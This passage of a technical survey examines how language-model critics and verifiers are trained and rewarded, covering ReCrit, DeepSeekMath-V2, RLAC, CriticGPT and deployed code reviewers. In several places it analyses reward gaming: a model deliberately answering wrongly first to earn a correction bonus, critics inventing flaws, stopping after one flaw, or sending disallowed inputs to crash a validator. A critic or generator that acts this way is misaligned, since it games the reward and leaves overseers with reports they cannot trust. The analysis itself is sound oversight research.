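R1-Distill-Qwen gained only 1.2 points from the second stage on AIME25 and nothing on AIME24 or OlympiadBench. This model had no control run with continued verdict training, so the 1.2 points may also come from longer training. Its generator already solved most of the problems in AIME24 and OlympiadBench, which left fewer wrong answers for better advice to fix.

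### Other ways to divide the reward

*ProCrit* adds the verdict and revision rewards together in a single stage. Its critic gives each answer a score of 0, 1 or 2. A score of 2 earns +1 if the answer is right and −1 if it is wrong, and a score of 0 earns the reverse. A score of 1 earns nothing, so the critic can express doubt without a penalty. The revision reward is +1 if the revision corrects a wrong answer, −1 if it makes a right answer wrong, and 0 otherwise.

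The zero is supposed to discourage generic feedback, but it can't here because there are only two possible labels, sarcastic or not, so this reward equals the change in correctness. The critic trains on groups of critiques of the same answer, so rewarding final correctness would give exactly the same advantages.

*Interactive Critique-Revision Training for Reliable Structured LLM Generation* (Yu, Imani and colleagues, 2026) gives the verdict reward to a critic and the revision reward to a generator. In its tax-form experiment, the generator fills in one line at a time, and the critic either stays silent or objects with a claim, an argument and evidence. The critic earns 1 for objecting to a wrong entry or staying silent about a right one. After an objection, the generator chooses between its original entry and a revised one, and earns 1 if its choice is correct.

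For each decision, the method calculates the reward of both options. One of the critic's options always earns 1 and the other 0, so the critic can learn from every entry, whereas in ordinary GRPO a critic learns nothing from a group of critiques that all earn the same reward. The generator can also learn to ignore false alarms. On TaxCalcBench, a test of tax calculations, this training gave more accurate results than the untrained models or reinforcement learning of the generator alone. But as with any verdict reward, the critic's reward doesn't depend on whether its evidence is sound or its suggested correction works.

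### ReCrit trains the answering model

A single model can also learn to answer and then correct itself, as in SCoRe. In Xi and colleagues' comparison using Qwen2.5-7B, SCoRe reached 56.5% on MATH and Critique-RL reached 58.4%, even though Critique-RL's generator stayed frozen during reinforcement learning.

*ReCrit* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also trains the answering model, despite its name. The model answers a multiple-choice science question and then receives a template message that challenges the answer, asks for a check or expresses agreement. The message contains no information about the question and is chosen at random, so the model can't use the message's tone to decide whether to change its answer. The paper's "critic accuracy" is the accuracy of the model's second answer.

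| First → second answer | Their name | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong → right | Correction | +1.0 |
| Right → right | Robustness | +0.6 |
| Wrong → wrong | Boundary | −0.1 |
| Right → wrong | Sycophancy | −1.0 |

For a given first answer, only the difference in reward between the two possible outcomes matters. Keeping a right answer adds 1.6 to the reward compared with abandoning it, while correcting a wrong answer adds 1.1 compared with repeating it. The reward therefore puts more weight on keeping right answers, even though a correction gets the largest bonus.

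Unlike a separate critic, the model in ReCrit also writes the first answer, so it could gain reward by starting with a mistake. A wrong answer followed by a right one earns 1.0, while two right answers earn only 0.6. ReCrit limits this incentive by applying the update mainly to the second answer. On the three tests, first-answer accuracy fell by up to 3 points for the 4-billion-parameter model but stayed level or rose for the 9-billion-parameter one.

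The average accuracy of second answers rose from 38.2% to 51.5% for the smaller model and from 45.4% to 55.6% for the larger one. The ablation for the larger model shows where the improvement came from (the last two columns are shares of all questions):

| Components, added one at a time | Second answers right | Wrong → right | Right → wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.4% | 2.8% | 2.7% |
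| Reward for the final answer | 45.0% | 3.9% | 3.7% |
| Reward for each type of change | 50.1% | 7.5% | 3.3% |
| Different weights for the four types | 51.2% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| More weight on the second answer in training | 53.0% | 8.1% | 1.7% |
| Separate model that picks the final answer | 55.6% | 13.5% | 4.6% |

The last row shows the effect of adding another model, not of the reward. Xu and colleagues trained this model, which is the same size, to read the answers and choose the final one. Adding it almost tripled the share of right answers that became wrong. Without it, the method still scores 53.0%, compared with an average of 48.9% for the best alternative they tested.

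The four-way reward would be less useful for a separate critic. If the critic trained with GRPO on groups of critiques of the same answer, dividing by the standard deviation would cancel the difference between 1.6 and 1.1, and the weights would be the same as with a reward of 1 for a correct revision and 0 for a wrong one. To make damage count more, a developer would have to weight right answers more heavily after this normalization or include more of them in the training data.

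### Why CTRL worked without a verdict reward

Xie and colleagues found the revision reward sufficient for CTRL, while Xi and colleagues found it inadequate. Their results are more consistent than their conclusions. CTRL improved on the supervised critic by 2 points in the rerun on MATH, and its original verdict scores also show the pattern that Xi and colleagues describe. During reinforcement learning, its F1 rose from 41.3 to 45.0 for one class of programs and fell from 95.5 to 93.2 for the other.

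Differences between the tasks probably explain part of the disagreement. On CodeContests, only 7.88% of the first programs passed, so a critic could object to nearly everything and usually be right. Setting the threshold for objecting at a 33% or a 71% chance of correctness makes little difference there, because almost every answer is clearly below both. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B got 75.7% of its first answers right, so a misplaced threshold affects many more answers.

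The critics were also prepared differently. CTRL's warm start used critiques written with access to the test results and accounted for most of its improvement in verdicts. Critique-RL's examples came from a small model without such information, and the filter checked only whether the revision was correct. A critique that called a correct answer incorrect could therefore pass the filter if the generator ignored the critique.

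Finally, CTRL's critic had 32 billion parameters, compared with 3 or 7 billion in the main Critique-RL experiments. Xie and colleagues tested untrained critics of different sizes, giving them test results. On average across three generators, critiques from the 7-billion-parameter model lowered pass rates by 14%, while those from the 32-billion-parameter model raised them by 16%. A larger critic may therefore need less help with judgement.

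Neither study varies these factors one at a time. A direct test would be to train the same code critic from CTRL's warm start with and without a verdict term in the reward, once on mostly wrong programs and once on an even mix of right and wrong ones.

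## Checking that the reported flaws exist

Neither a verdict reward nor a revision reward measures whether the flaws named in a critique exist. Some projects therefore check the flaws directly and give the critic a lower reward for inventing them.

A model can correctly reject a mathematical proof for bad reasons. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had experts mark the errors in 888 model-written proofs of university-level problems, then asked ten models to judge the proofs. When they counted only rejections whose reasons agreed with the experts' notes, rather than every rejection of an invalid proof, the models' average score fell by 12.3 percentage points. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but only 55.1% for acceptable reasons, so about a quarter of its correct rejections were based on wrong or incomplete reasons.

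### Why checking is easier than finding

Checking a reported flaw is easier than finding one, because the checker already knows where to look and what to look for, while a critic has to search the whole answer. One run of the file function confirms that it opens /safedir_backup/keys.txt, and another refutes the claim that ".." gets past the check. But a critic has to think of symbolic links before testing for them.

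*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a model's proof about a rectangle divided into smaller rectangles, no three of which share a corner. The proof includes the false claim that every cut must then run right across the large rectangle, leaving parallel strips. Expert annotators had marked the proof as valid, and Nie and colleagues found the error only when they rechecked the labels. A small sketch is enough to confirm the error. If a square has one piece across the top half and two side by side below, no three pieces share a corner, but the vertical cut stops halfway up.

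In one comparison, gpt-oss-120b scored an AUROC of 0.68 when it judged whole solutions to research-level problems and 0.90 when it judged single alleged errors. AUROC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen bad item a worse score than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing scores 0.5. The gap probably overstates how much easier it is to check an alleged error than to judge a whole solution, because the first test could include flawed solutions whose errors nobody had found, and the second could not include those errors. The labels also came from different sources, with people labelling the solutions and another model labelling the alleged errors.

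People seem to find checking easier too. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) gave 64 school maths questions to annotators with university degrees. The annotators got 66% right when they answered alone, 83% when they compared two other people's answers, and 91% when they also had two critiques of those answers. Each step drew on more people's work than the last, so a fairer comparison uses voting in the earlier steps to equalise the total effort. The scores are then 82%, 87% and 91%, which means that adding critiques gave only two or three more correct answers.

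Most of the models tested gained little or nothing from critiquing critiques as an extra stage. On hard maths problems, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct reached the right answer 34.6% of the time when it critiqued two answers and 35.2% when it critiqued two critiques. When both original answers were wrong, it was right less than 2% of the time at either stage. A model that hasn't been trained to check critiques may therefore be bad at it, which is one reason to train it.

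### How DeepSeekMath-V2 trains its critic

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a proof critic, which they call a verifier, and a meta-verifier that checks its critiques. Neither model gets a reference solution.

1. *Score proofs.* A model wrote proofs for problems from a collection of 17,503, mostly from olympiads and similar contests. Mathematical experts scored a sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound one with small errors or omissions got 0.5, and one with a fatal error or gap got 0.
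2. *Train a first critic.* The critic lists the problems in a proof and gives its own score $s'$. If the experts' score is $s$, the critic earns $1-|s'-s|$, or nothing if it ignores the required format.
3. *Grade the critiques.* Experts graded this critic's output. A critique got 0 if all the flaws it reported were false. It got 0.5 if only some were false, if its wording was inaccurate, or if its score did not match the flaws. Otherwise it got 1.
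4. *Train the meta-verifier.* Another model learned by reinforcement learning to predict these grades, after first writing down what was wrong with the critique.
5. *Train the critic again.* The meta-verifier's grade now multiplies the critic's reward:

$$R = R_{\text{format}}\cdot R_{\text{score}}\cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

In the last step the critic also practised the meta-verifier's task, so the finished model can do both jobs.

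Suppose the experts gave the strip proof a score of 0, and three critiques of it follow the required format:

| Critique | Score reward | Meta-verifier's grade | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score 0, because cuts need not run right across | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Score 0, because the proof assumes equal pieces (invented) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Score 0.5, because cuts need not run right across | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

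The score reward alone would be the same for the first two critiques. The third critique loses reward both because its score is too high and because that score doesn't fit such a serious flaw. If it had reported a real but minor flaw instead, a score of 0.5 would have fitted, and the total reward would have been 0.5.

Multiplying the rewards matters. If the critic earned the average of the two, the invented flaw would still bring in 0.5.

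Multiplying the score reward by the grade also changes which response is best when the critic can't identify a flaw. Suppose a proof deserves 0.5, and the critic can predict that score but not what is wrong. Giving a made-up reason now earns 0, while calling the proof perfect earns 0.5 (half the score reward times a full grade for reporting nothing false). Naming a suspected flaw therefore gives a higher expected reward only if the flaw is more than 50% likely to be real.

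### Did the critiques improve?

On proofs held out from training, the average grade of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the critic's scores stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier assigned those grades, and the critic had just been trained to raise them. Some of the gain could come from wording that the meta-verifier overrates or from errors that it misses. Shao and colleagues do not report expert grades for the critiques before and after training.

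The finished system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates. It did this by writing and criticising proofs on a large scale, so its critiques must have been useful. The paper doesn't include a version trained without the meta-verifier, so it is unclear how much the meta-verifier contributed.

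Kong and colleagues made that comparison with another model, of 35 billion parameters. One version was rewarded only for its verdict, the other for agreeing with the experts' notes on the verdict, the errors and the reasons. The second version rejected 72.1% of invalid proofs, against 67.3% for the first, and accepted slightly more valid ones (66.1% against 65.5%). This test counted only verdicts, so the gain can't be due to reasons that merely satisfied the checker. However, the test covered only 94 proofs, so the 4.8-point difference in rejections amounts to at most four or five proofs.

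Their checker had an easier task than DeepSeek's because it could compare each critique with the experts' notes. It agreed with human assessments 96.7% of the time.

### Training the checker on single flaws

DeepSeek's meta-verifier gives one grade to a whole critique. Nie and colleagues check each alleged error separately. Their critic looks for errors in the full solution and then in smaller and smaller parts of it. For each alleged error, the checker reads the whole solution 16 times and each time classifies the error as not real, minor or substantial. The system rejects the solution if any one error gets enough votes for "substantial".

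They trained the checker on 1,687 alleged errors and left the critic unchanged. Labeling took little human work. If a solution was valid, no error alleged in it could be substantial. If it was invalid, a model given the reference answer checked each alleged error five times, and the error entered the training set only if at least three checks found it substantial.

The table shows the share of invalid solutions that each method rejected while wrongly rejecting at most 5% of the valid ones. All the methods used gpt-oss-120b, a fairly weak model by 2026 standards, to simulate the case where problems are too hard for the judge.

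| | Putnam problems | Hard2Verify (olympiad-style problems) | Research problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 votes on the whole solution | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| Separate critic and checker, untrained | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| Checker trained, every error in an invalid solution labelled real | 84.8% | 82.6% | 60.0% |
| Checker trained on checked labels | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |

Most of the improvement on the research problems came from separating the two jobs, before any training. The difference between the last two rows shows the value of checking the labels. Critiques of an invalid solution can report invented flaws as well as real ones, and a checker trained to treat both as real learns to confirm the invented ones. The researchers chose the rejection thresholds on the test solutions, which inflates the results of every method that has a threshold. With a threshold chosen on other Putnam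 solutions, the untrained version still rejected 45 of the 58 invalid solutions and 2 of the 50 valid ones.

### Labels from repeated checks

A critic that trains a generator soon needs new training data, because the generator's remaining errors become harder to spot. In DeepSeekMath-V2, the generator also has to critique its own proof. Its reward is 0.76 times the proof's score plus 0.24 times the reward for the self-critique. If the proof fails, the generator can still receive up to 0.24 for an honest critique, but it receives nothing if it calls the proof perfect.

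Experts could not keep up with the new proofs, so Shao and colleagues first showed them several of the critic's analyses to speed up their work. They then noticed that reviewing these analyses was exactly the meta-verifier's task, and automated the whole procedure:

1. The critic analyses each proof $n$ times.
2. Whenever an analysis reports a flaw, the model checks that analysis $m$ times. The analysis stands if a majority of the checks confirm it.
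3. If at least $k$ of the analyses with the lowest score stand, the proof gets that score.
4. If no analysis with a confirmed flaw remains, the proof gets 1. In unclear cases, the researchers discard the proof or send it to an expert.

The numbers show why repetition helps. Suppose a single analysis finds a subtle flaw only 20% of the time. With 16 analyses, the chance that at least two find it is 86%. Now suppose a single check wrongly confirms an invented flaw 20% of the time. A majority of five checks would do so only 6% of the time. (These values are for illustration, since the paper doesn't give its own.)

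Both calculations assume that the attempts fail independently. If the model can't recognise a certain kind of flaw, it will miss it in all 16 analyses. The proof then gets a label of 1, and a later critic that notices the flaw loses reward for reporting it.

This procedure replaced human labels completely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues say that its labels agreed well with experts' judgements in spot checks, but they give no figures.

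In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) built on this work using Nemotron 3 Ultra, an open NVIDIA model. About an eighth of their 414,890 supervised fine-tuning examples showed a model checking a critique. In reinforcement learning, they kept most of DeepSeek's reward for proofs but dropped the part that rewarded self-critique.

### One likely failure at a time

*RLAC* (reinforcement learning with adversarial critic, 2025) uses an external validator, such as a program or an encyclopedia lookup, to check the critic's claims. The critic identifies one probable flaw in an answer, and the validator tests whether the flaw exists. If it does, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the generator gets 0; otherwise the rewards are reversed.

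The idea is to avoid checking everything. Let $R(a,c)$ be 1 if answer $a$ meets requirement $c$ and 0 if it does not. An answer is fully correct only if it meets every requirement, and

$$\prod_c R(a,c)=\min_c R(a,c)$$

so a single failed requirement settles the matter. A perfect critic would always name one if it existed, and one check per answer would be enough. A weak critic lets bad answers through, which is why the method trains the critic along with the generator. Both learn by DPO from pairs of better and worse outputs.

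The first task was to write short biographies. The critic points to a sentence and states the false claim in it. The validator first makes sure that the sentence really contains that claim, since otherwise the critic could earn its reward by making up a false claim and attributing it to the generator. It then checks the claim against Wikipedia. These are the results for Qwen3-8B and biographies of eight sentences:

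| Training | Correct facts | Wrong facts | Share of facts correct | Checks during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 0.653 | – |
| Fixed reward model | 23.3 | 8.9 | 0.723 | – |
| Checking every fact | 25.1 | 3.8 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 24.3 | 3.0 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

RLAC was slightly more accurate than checking every fact and needed less than a fifth of the checks. The test covered only 50 people, and every trained model except the one with the fixed reward model had learned from the same fact-checker that the test used.

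In the second task, the critic writes an input that should make a program fail. The validator runs the program and a reference solution on this input, and a difference in their outputs confirms the bug. For one 7-billion-parameter model, the average score on coding tests rose from 50.8 to 53.2, compared with 52.3 for training on the existing tests. For another, it rose from 55.1 to 56.6, compared with 55.9.

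RLAC ran 192,000 test cases and the standard method ran 7.86 million, but much of this difference came from RLAC using 2,000 problems instead of about 22,000. Per problem, RLAC ran roughly 96 test cases and the standard method roughly 357.

Training with random labels in place of the validator's results made the biographies slightly worse than no training. For the 4-billion-parameter model, freezing the critic gave about the same share of correct facts as letting it keep learning (0.825 and 0.817), but the generator got there by writing less, with 17.8 correct facts per biography instead of 21.6. By then, only about 19% of the claims that the frozen critic objected to were false. Roughly 18% of all the claims in those biographies were false, so the critic was doing little better than picking claims at random. When the critic kept learning, about 40% of the claims it objected to were false.

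*OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) uses a simple rule to check the flaws a critic reports in images. The critic draws a box around the flaw, and its reward is the area where this box overlaps the true one, divided by the total area the two boxes cover. A box of the right size but shifted sideways by half its width earns a reward of one third. Accuracy rose during training much as it did when the reward came from a model comparing written explanations with a reference. But the box shows only where the flaw is, so a critic could describe the flaw wrongly and still earn the full reward.

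### When the checker has the same blind spots

A checker can reject an invented flaw only if it judges the point more accurately than the critic did. In DeepSeekMath-V2, the critic and the checker start from closely related models and eventually become a single model, so they probably make many of the same errors.

The results of Moshkov and colleagues at the 2026 IMO suggest how this can go wrong. Official graders gave their system 30 points out of 42, just enough for a gold medal. The system's own critics had estimated about 32, and a separate jury of models later made about the same estimate, so it did not reveal the error. The whole difference came from two proofs that received one point each from the graders. Moshkov and colleagues attribute this small overestimate to a blind spot that the models share.

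External validators can also be wrong. If RLAC's reference solution has the same bug as the program under test, their outputs match, and the critic gets no reward for finding a real flaw. In the coding experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote the reference solutions and the researchers kept those that did well on the existing tests, so bugs that those tests miss could remain in the reference. The validator also counts a crash as a confirmed failure, so a critic might learn to send input that the task never allowed.

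### Easy flaws and missed flaws

RLAC gives the critic a reward of 1 for any confirmed failure, however trivial. The critic's expected reward is therefore higher for reporting a wrong date that is almost certain to be confirmed than for reporting a serious misstatement that is less likely to be confirmed.

DeepSeek's reward has a similar effect on long critiques. Once a critique of a worthless proof has named one fatal flaw and given the right score, it earns 1. Adding a second flaw that has probability $q$ of being real changes the expected reward to

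$$q\cdot 1+(1-q)\cdot 0.5=\frac{1+q}{2}$$

which is below 1 unless the critic is certain. The safest critique reports one flaw and stops. This is enough to reject a proof, but someone who wants to repair the proof needs the full list.

The three grades are also too coarse to show which of the earlier critiques of the file function deserves the highest score. Critiques A and C each mix true and false claims, so each would get 0.5. Critique B contains only true nitpicks, but these don't justify calling the function incorrect, so it would probably get 0.5 too. The separate labels that Nie and colleagues use for minor and substantial errors would at least rank B last.

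These checks cover only the flaws that the critic reports. DeepSeek instructs its meta-verifier to accept a critique that finds no errors, even when the proof is obviously wrong. Only the score reward penalises such a critique, and the penalty doesn't depend on which flaw the critic missed. Nie and colleagues met the same limit on Hard2Verify, where training the checker brought no gain because the untrained checker already confirmed nearly everything useful that the critic had found. To reject more solutions, they would have needed a critic that found more errors.

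A list of the real flaws also makes it possible to reward the critic for completeness. Kong and colleagues had experts check each proof to the end instead of stopping at the first error, and their reward takes into account how many of those errors the critic covers. This took about 2,000 expert annotations, and such lists can still miss flaws. Hard2Verify's experts passed 42 solutions as valid, but Nie and colleagues found that five of them were not.

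## Balancing missed flaws against false alarms

A critic that reports more of the flaws it suspects will miss fewer real ones but raise more false alarms. Better training can reduce both kinds of error, but developers still have to decide how readily the critic should report a problem.

### Why longer critiques contain more of both

Suppose a critic has five suspicions about a program and knows how likely each one is to be a real flaw: 90%, 60%, 30%, 10% and 10%. On average, two of the five are real. The table shows what happens as the critic reports more of them, starting with the likeliest:

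| Suspicions reported | Real flaws (average) | Invented flaws (average) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 90% | 45% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 60% | 90% |
| 5 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 40% | 100% |

(Recall here covers only flaws that the critic suspects.)

Adding a comment to a critique can't lower recall, but it lowers precision if the comment is less likely to be right than the average comment before it. McAleese and colleagues found the same tradeoff between models, with those that invented bugs more often also catching more real ones.

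*OpenCodeReview* (2026) measured the trade-off between precision and recall for current code reviewers, using 1,505 reference comments. Its own system had a precision of 25–38% and a recall of 12–20%, depending on the underlying model. With two of the models, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had a higher recall (23–29%) but a precision of only 7–8%. With a third, its precision was 16% and its recall 13%. All these precision figures are probably too low, because a comment about a real problem counts as wrong if it matches none of the reference comments.

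### Why no single balance suits every use

How often a false alarm occurs depends partly on how common flaws are. Let $m$ be the share of programs that are faulty, $t$ the share of faulty programs that a critic rejects, and $u$ the share of correct programs that it rejects. The share of its rejections that are false alarms is

$$\frac{(1-m)\,u}{(1-m)\,u+m\,t}$$

*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) tested six models on short functions. If 10% of programs were faulty, 34.7% of the models' rejections would be false alarms, but if 30% were faulty, only 12.1% would be. Both figures imply that a correct program was about 6% as likely to be rejected as a faulty one. The same models would seem very reliable on a test with equal numbers of faulty and correct programs, because false alarms would make up under 6% of rejections. The results also depend on how programs are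 labeled as correct or faulty. With a different set of labels, the figures for 10% and 30% would be 59.2% and 27.3%.

The harm done by each kind of error also depends on what the program is for. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), GPT-4o judged whether programs met their requirements. On one set of basic tasks, also asking it to explain its verdict reduced the number of faulty programs it accepted from 19 to 0. But the number of correct programs it rejected rose from 184 to 451, or about 14 more false alarms for each additional faulty program caught. That trade-off might be acceptable for software that controls a medical device, but probably not for a throwaway script.

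When a generator uses the critique to revise its answer, the balance between missed flaws and false alarms depends on how often the generator corrects wrong answers and how often it makes correct ones wrong. For a human reader, the balance depends mostly on the reader's time and patience.

### CriticGPT's search procedure

Reinforcement learning made CriticGPT cautious, so McAleese and colleagues added a search procedure, force sampling beam search, that makes it look for more problems. The procedure relies on the format of the critiques, in which each comment follows a quoted passage from the answer.

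1. *Force a quotation.* The procedure adds the characters that open a quotation, so the critic has to quote a passage and comment on it. The critic writes four continuations, each of which may contain several comments.
2. *Keep the best two.* The reward model scores the four critiques, and the two with the highest scores go on to the next round.
3. *Reopen them.* The procedure removes the marker that ends each critique. It also deletes the last paragraph if it contains no quotation, as when the critic closes by saying that the issues must be addressed. It then opens a new quotation, and the critic writes four continuations of each critique.
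4. *Repeat.* The search runs for four rounds in total.
5. *Choose.* From the critiques produced in all the rounds, the procedure selects the one with the highest value of

$$r + b\,h$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score, $h$ is the number of quoted passages and $b$ is a bonus for each passage.

The first round produces 4 critiques and each of the other three rounds produces 2 × 4 = 8, for a total of 28. With $n$ continuations, $k$ critiques kept and $d$ rounds, the total is $n[k(d-1)+1]$.

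The bonus determines how long the chosen critique is. Suppose these are the best critiques of each length (the scores are invented):

| Comments | Reward score | Total, $b=0$ | Total, $b=0.2$ | Total, $b=0.4$ | Total, $b=0.7$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | **1.5** | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | **2.0** | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.9 | **2.7** | 3.9 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | **4.0** |

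A longer critique is chosen as long as each additional comment lowers the reward score by less than the bonus $b$. Increasing $b$ therefore raises the critic's recall and lowers its precision, without retraining.

McAleese and colleagues used four values of $b$, which produced critiques averaging 2, 3, 4 and 5 quoted passages. The standard version of CriticGPT uses the third setting. They also applied the search to prompted ChatGPT, using the same reward model. ChatGPT's critiques became more comprehensive, but no setting gave them high precision, so the search could not replace critic training.

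The bonus counts every quoted passage, whether or not the comment on it is true. Only the reward model's score works against invented flaws, so the search is likely to keep false claims the model overrates. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that the rate of nitpicks and invented bugs remained quite high even with their method. They also do not know which setting would be best for collecting ChatGPT's training data.

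The reward model can also help decide which critiques people should see first. When McAleese and colleagues prioritized answers whose critiques scored highly, reviewers were more likely to find a real problem and saw fewer invented ones.

### People working with the critic

In another experiment, contractors wrote critiques on a form prefilled with CriticGPT's comments. They often left comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often edited them or added their own.

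On natural bugs, these teams wrote much more comprehensive critiques than contractors working alone. Their critiques were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's, but they included fewer nitpicks and invented bugs. When McAleese and colleagues plotted comprehensiveness against false or trivial claims, the teams achieved a better trade-off than the model alone could reach at any setting of the length bonus.

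Deleting comments can explain this result. Suppose a critique lists two real flaws and two invented ones. If a contractor, doing the same job as a meta-verifier, removes one of the invented flaws, precision rises from 50% to 67% and recall stays the same.

The advantage did not extend to overall ratings, however. Raters preferred the teams' critiques to those of unaided contractors 60.4% of the time, and preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the contractors' 62.8% of the time. Teams therefore seem most useful where false claims are especially harmful.

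### When a comment is worth making

OpenAI's newer code reviewer, part of its Codex coding system, has to be accurate enough that developers keep using it. Trębacz and colleagues state the aim as an expected value. Let $p$ be the chance that a comment is right, $S$ the cost it saves if it is right, $V$ the cost of checking it and $F$ the further cost of a false alarm. The expected benefit is

$$pS - V - (1-p)F$$

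This is positive if $p(S+F) > V+F$, so a comment is worth making when

$$p > \frac{V+F}{S+F}$$

Suppose checking a comment takes 5 minutes, a false alarm wastes another 10, and catching a real bug now saves 60 minutes later. The comment is worth making only if the chance that it is right exceeds 15/70, or about 21%. If the comment concerns a typo and would save only 2 minutes, the threshold is 15/12, or 125%, so the comment isn't worth making even if it is certainly right. The same is true of any comment that would save no more time than it takes to check.

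With these numbers, the critic in the first example should report its first three suspicions and leave out the two with a 10% chance of being right. Reporting all five would still give a precision of 40%, well above the threshold, but each of the last two comments would leave the reader 8 minutes worse off on average. The threshold applies to each comment separately, so average precision doesn't show whether a critic's least certain comments are worth reporting.

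The rule depends on good estimates of $p$. A comment with a 30% chance of being right saves 6 minutes on average, but if the critic is overconfident and the true chance is 15%, the comment wastes 4.5 minutes on average.

Checking can also take much longer than 5 minutes. In the case where Trębacz needed an hour to confirm that a comment was right, saving 60 minutes would not have justified the check. If catching the bug would have saved ten hours, a 12% chance that the comment was right would have been enough. A critic can lower the threshold by making its comments easier to check, for example by including an input that makes the program fail.

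Trębacz and colleagues call their choice of balance an "opinionated guess" and let developers adjust it through written instructions, which range from reporting only the most serious and certain problems to reporting as many as possible. These instructions trade missed flaws against false alarms. Giving GPT-5 access to the whole repository and letting it run code improved both, as the reviewer caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms.

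### Figures from reviewers in use

The Codex reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests that OpenAI's coding agent wrote entirely by itself.

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes a code reviewer in which several agents look for bugs, check the findings to remove false alarms, and rank the rest by severity. After Anthropic introduced it, the share of the company's pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. According to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*, the company first wanted its reviewer to be thorough, but later concluded that developers preferred fewer, more useful comments.

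| Reviewer | How often it reports something | Response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Codex reviewer | 36% of pull requests written entirely by Codex | 46% of comments on these led to a change |
| Anthropic's Code Review | 84% of pull requests with over 1,000 changed lines, 31% of those with under 50 | engineers marked under 1% of findings as incorrect |
| GitHub's Copilot code review | 71% of reviews | no acceptance rate given |

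The reviewers worked on different code, so the table can't show which is best. The response figures also measure different things. Engineers at Anthropic may have ignored some false findings without marking them, so the true error rate could be well above 1%. Developers at OpenAI may have decided not to act on some correct comments, so more than 46% of the comments may have been right. None of the figures measures recall, because when a reviewer reports nothing, either the code is sound or the reviewer missed a bug.

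Trębacz and colleagues tested recall separately, using problems that people had already confirmed. Even with little time to reason, the reviewer found a large share of the serious problems. More reasoning mainly reduced false alarms and made the reviewer's confidence more accurate. But the test could not measure how well the reviewer found new problems.

Instructions can raise recall considerably when a project has rules that are not obvious from the code. *Custom Code Review rules for Codex* (Srikanth, 2026) reports that, in OpenAI's tests on changes that broke such rules, the reviewer found 98% of the violations when the repository contained written review rules and 58.3% without them. OpenAI also tested whether the reviewer stayed silent about acceptable changes, but Srikanth gives no figures, so the effect on false alarms is unknown. Broad instructions easily produced irrelevant comments,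 and Srikanth recommends a few narrow rules that also tell developers what is allowed.

### Why a checker used in training can be stricter

Trębacz and colleagues argue that OpenAI should not use the same checker for training a model and for reviewing developers' code. During training, a false alarm wastes no one's time, and the checker can use extra information about the task. A code reviewer has to infer what the developer intended and keep the developer's trust. OpenAI therefore accepts an over-sensitive checker in training but gives up some recall in the reviewer it releases.

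*OS-Themis* (2026), which concerns critics that reward agents for operating graphical interfaces, offers a more formal argument. Let $\rho$ be the share of successful attempts that the critic accepts and $\alpha$ the share of failed attempts that it accepts. If the agent succeeds with probability $s$, its average reward is

$$\rho s+\alpha(1-s)=\alpha+(\rho-\alpha)s$$

so an improvement in $s$ raises the reward in proportion to $\rho-\alpha$. Compare two critics of an agent that succeeds 10% of the time:

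| | Successes accepted ($\rho$) | Failures accepted ($\alpha$) | $\rho-\alpha$ | Share of rewarded attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient critic | 95% | 30% | 0.65 | 26% |
| Strict critic | 80% | 5% | 0.75 | 64% |

The strict critic wrongly rejects four times as many successes as the lenient one, but it gives the agent a clearer signal because about three quarters of the attempts the lenient critic rewards are failures. Strictness stops helping when the critic rejects so many successes that the agent rarely earns a reward.

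False alarms in training are also harmful when they follow a pattern. If a checker always objects to a certain harmless way of writing code, the generator will learn to avoid it. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a generator trained this way may become too cautious or adopt an artificial style.

### Unequal rewards for the two kinds of error

Developers can also set the balance while training the critic. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* normally gives a correct verdict a reward of 0.7, whether the answer being judged is right or wrong. It also tests a reward of 0.6 for recognising a right answer and 0.8 for recognising a wrong one, and then the reverse.

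Let $a$ be the reward for correctly approving a right answer and $w$ the reward for correctly rejecting a wrong one. If an answer has probability $q$ of being right, approving it earns $qa$ on average and rejecting it earns $(1-q)w$. The critic should therefore approve only if

$$q>\frac{w}{a+w}$$

If the critic earns equal rewards for correctly judging right and wrong answers, this threshold is 50%. With a reward of 0.6 for right answers and 0.8 for wrong ones, it is 57%, and with the two rewards swapped, it is 43%. For the critic to approve only answers that are at least 90% likely to be right, the reward for wrong answers would need to be nine times the reward for right ones.

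As expected, a larger reward for recognising wrong answers gave "higher precision" and "lower recall". The paper seems to treat right answers as the positive class, since a critic rewarded more for rejecting answers should reject more of them. Its approvals then become more reliable, but it approves fewer of the right answers and so raises more false alarms. Measured by the flaws it finds, the same critic has higher recall and probably lower precision.

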